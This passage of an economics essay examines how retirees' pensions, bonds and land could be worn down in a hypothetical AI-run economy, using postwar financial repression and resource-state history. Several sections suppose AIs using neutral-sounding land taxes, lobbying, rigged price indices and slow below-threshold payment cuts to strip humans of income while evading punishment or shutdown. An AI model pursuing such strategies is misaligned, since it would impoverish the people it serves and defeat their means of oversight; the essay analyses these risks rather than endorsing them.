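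Lenders who expect inflation ask for more interest, so a government that relied on surprising them would soon have to pay more to borrow. It can avoid this by leaving them nowhere better to put their money, which economists call financial repression. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes how rich countries after the Second World War capped interest rates, restricted investment abroad, and made institutions such as pension funds hold government debt. Americans could not legally own gold bars until the end of 1974. Savers with few choices will accept a poor return even if they expect inflation.

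In 1951 the US Treasury offered holders of 2.5 percent bonds an exchange into new ones that paid 2.75 percent but that nobody could resell. A senior Treasury official, William McChesney Martin, told the Federal Reserve's policy committee that some people would think this was a "trick issue", and that they would be right.

*Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (Acalin and Ball 2023) measures how much American bondholders' low returns reduced the government's debt. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve capped interest rates on government debt at levels ranging from 0.375 percent for short-term bills to 2.5 percent for 30-year bonds. The government ended wartime price controls in June 1946, and inflation averaged 7.1 percent a year over the next five fiscal years. A bondholder who earned 2.5 percent a year and reinvested the interest would have lost about a fifth of her purchasing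 power over those five years.

US federal debt fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974, a drop of 83 points. Acalin and Ball simulated what would have happened without the caps on interest rates or any surprise inflation, and found that these distortions alone account for 28 points of the drop. Budget surpluses alone account for 17, and the interaction between the surpluses and the distortions for 6. Economic growth, which is usually credited with the whole drop, accounts for the remaining 32. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that low real interest rates saved governments in 12 countries between 1 and 5 percent of GDP a year from 1945 to 1980.

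In an AI-run economy, people would have little escape as lenders, because money they moved out of bonds would probably end up in another AI-run institution. But inflation takes from every bondholder at the same rate, so if AIs held 95 percent of the bonds, they would bear 95 percent of the loss, and many would object. The deciding party could avoid this by offering people a retirement bond that paid a slightly higher rate, but that only humans could hold and nobody could resell. AIs could then switch to bonds that rise with prices, leaving only humans to lose from inflation on bonds they had freely chosen.

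People could also ask for bonds linked to prices. The US government has sold these since 1997, and Acalin and Ball note that surprise inflation does not erode them. But somebody has to choose which prices the index tracks. Suppose 95 percent of the index consists of things that AIs buy, which get 20 percent cheaper in a year, and the other 5 percent is food and housing, which get 5 percent more expensive. The index falls by almost 19 percent. If all payments on the retiree's bond followed the index, her $4,000 would shrink to $3,250 in a year when her groceries cost more. This could happen even if the index were an accurate average for the economy as a whole.

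### Taxes that single nobody out

A government can also pay the interest on its bonds and then tax part of it back. A 2 percent annual wealth tax would take $2,000 of the $4,000 the retiree earns each year from her $100,000 bond. An AI earning a 30 percent return on its capital would pay the same tax rate but lose only a fifteenth of its return. If the government then spent the revenue on power lines and data centers, AIs as a group could get back more than they paid.

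A land tax could do even more damage, because it would reach the farmland people had bought for safety. Many economists like land taxes because they don't discourage anyone from working or building. In the earlier example, the land that feeds one worker could instead hold solar panels that earn $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. An assessor would normally value a plot at its most profitable use, so a tax of 80 percent of that annual value would come to about $3,500 a year. An AI with solar panels could pay this out of earnings, but a person growing food there to eat would have no earnings to pay it from and would eventually have to sell.

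AIs with a say in tax policy could therefore drive people off their land with a tax law that never mentioned humans. They would have some reason to hesitate, because the same law would also drive out any AI that used land less profitably than its neighbors. But each AI could calculate in advance what it would owe at a given rate, so a tax would worry them less than a seizure.

### Who would keep paying for pensions

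Most state pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning the state uses today's workers' contributions to pay today's retirees. If workers earn an average of $60,000 a year, contribute 20 percent of it, and outnumber retirees two to one, each retiree gets $24,000 a year. Workers accept this partly because they expect the next generation to do the same for them, and retirees vote against politicians who threaten it.

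Without wages, taxes on AI-run firms would have to replace these contributions. In the earlier examples, human claims cost 5 percent of output. If the retiree's mix of income is typical, pensions are three-fifths of that, or 3 percent of output. The main question is why AIs, or the people who own them, would consent to these taxes.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs could be in a similar position to today's taxpayers. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays about 20 percent of it to old people, most of them strangers and some of them millionaires. Taxpayers do this because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well, and few do it out of love. Patel expects AIs to reason the same way as long as the tax is bearable and the law lets them work, but he says they might defect if the tax were 99 percent.

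Critics answer that taxpayers have other reasons to support the old. The young expect to grow old, many love their parents, and politicians who want to cut pensions need pensioners' votes. AIs would have no aging parents, and Assadi and Filan disagreed about whether AIs would expect anything like retirement. The need for pensioners' votes would probably outlast the other reasons, because human votes would still count wherever elections mattered.

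Patel's comparison also leaves out the option of campaigning for lower taxes, which taxpayers have always had. Suppose moving abroad would cost an AI-run firm 10 percent of its income, while its share of a campaign to cut the pension tax from 3 percent to 2 percent would cost 0.01 percent. The firm would then stay and campaign. Even an AI that fully respected human law could do this, since lobbying is legal.

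Trammell and Ho give Patel's view some support by explaining how rich countries' spending on people whose labor earns little can sustain itself. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organize against him, because their taxes fund the courts that force him to pay. Each of them keeps paying because the same would happen to him if he stopped, whether or not the people who receive the money are useful.

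But Trammell and Ho point out that the same logic would let a group of robot owners support everyone else without any government policy. Each owner would make a yearly transfer to the public because the others would refuse to deal with anyone who didn't. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. A pension paid for by AIs would be more secure, because a statute and an agency would back it. Still, AIs that agreed among themselves to punish tax evasion could also agree on a lower tax. Today's welfare states are good evidence that people can go on supporting others who earn nothing, but weaker evidence about taxpayers who have no chance of ever needing the support.

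### States that do not need their people

A more pessimistic argument, known as the intelligence curse, is that governments would have less reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts if their revenue came from AI-run firms instead of taxes on ordinary people. These services make people more productive and so raise more tax, which matters less to states that live on oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Unlike oil, AI would not run out, and it could also replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state has to keep on its side.

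Resource-rich states have a mixed record on welfare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers in such countries spend on welfare when they fear an uprising. Pensioners in an AI-run economy could not rely on that motive, because a government with AI police would have little reason to fear an uprising.

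Norway is the more hopeful case. It already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it discovered oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Our retiree's country might be like Norway if its elections still decided who governed. Nearly every voter would then live on a pension, bonds or shares, and there would be no working majority to resent the cost. This makes pensions look safer than they are today for as long as governments obey the voters, but the intelligence curse is a reason they might stop.

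Competition between countries would add to the pressure. Suppose capital returns 30 percent a year, and one country takes a tenth of that return to support its people while another takes nothing. If everyone reinvests what is left, capital grows by 27 percent a year in the first country and 30 percent in the second. If both started with the same amount, the second country would have about 60 percent more capital after 20 years. Its government might also have a stronger army by then, and AI-run firms would have had two decades to move there.

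### Which claim would go first

The pension would be the easiest of the three to erode, since no AI would draw one and the retiree could not sell hers. A legislature would have to change the law publicly, but the change could be as dull as raising pensions each year by one percentage point less than inflation. After 20 years, her $24,000 pension would buy what about $19,600 buys today. With a gap of two points, it would buy what about $16,000 buys today.

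The bond comes second because inflation is harder to target at humans than a change to a pension formula. AIs hold bonds too, and some of them would complain. Separating human bonds from AI bonds would take preparation that people might notice. Once that was done, inflation would be less noticeable than a pension cut, because the retiree would still receive the $4,000 she was promised, though it would buy less.

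Shares are the hardest to devalue deliberately. Whoever decided to do it would have to hold back distributions or reward managers in firm after firm, and the firms' AI shareholders would lose money alongside the human ones unless somebody compensated them. Dilution through saving would cost nothing and attract no attention, but it would lower only the retiree's share of the economy, and her income could keep rising. She should therefore worry most about her pension, which provides three-fifths of her income.

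Slow erosion also weakens the reasons to pay, because the people who could punish a refusal have to agree on when to act. In the earlier example, a deciding party owed 100 a year, worth 2,000 today at a 5 percent discount rate, and gained 500 by refusing to pay at a one-off cost of 1,500. Suppose people tolerate any cut of less than 5 percent a year. The party could then lower the payments by 4 percent every year, which reduces their present value to 100 / (0.05 + 0.04), or 1,111, and saves it 889 without a penalty. Raising the cost of a refusal to 2,500 would be enough to rule it out, but the party would still gain 889 through gradual cuts. Switches that let people turn off machines would have the same weakness, since few people would shut down their own income over a 4 percent cut.

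Creditors also seem to remember slow losses less well. NML pursued Argentina for more than a decade over an open default, whereas Reinhart and Sbrancia remark that people had apparently forgotten how postwar governments wore down their debts. Inflation can still drive savers away if they have somewhere else to put their money. In Argentina, it was so extreme that the real return on government debt averaged −21.5 percent a year between 1945 and 1980. Savers moved their money abroad, and by the late 1970s the government relied mostly on foreign-currency debt, which it could not inflate away.

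Human holders could try to make a gradual loss easier to recognize by defining in advance what counts as a default. A treaty might promise them at least 5 percent of output and treat anything less as a default, whatever the cause. That would cover the combined effect of inflation, taxes and dilution, and people would know when to act. But they would also need to know how large output was, and for that they would probably depend on figures compiled by AIs.
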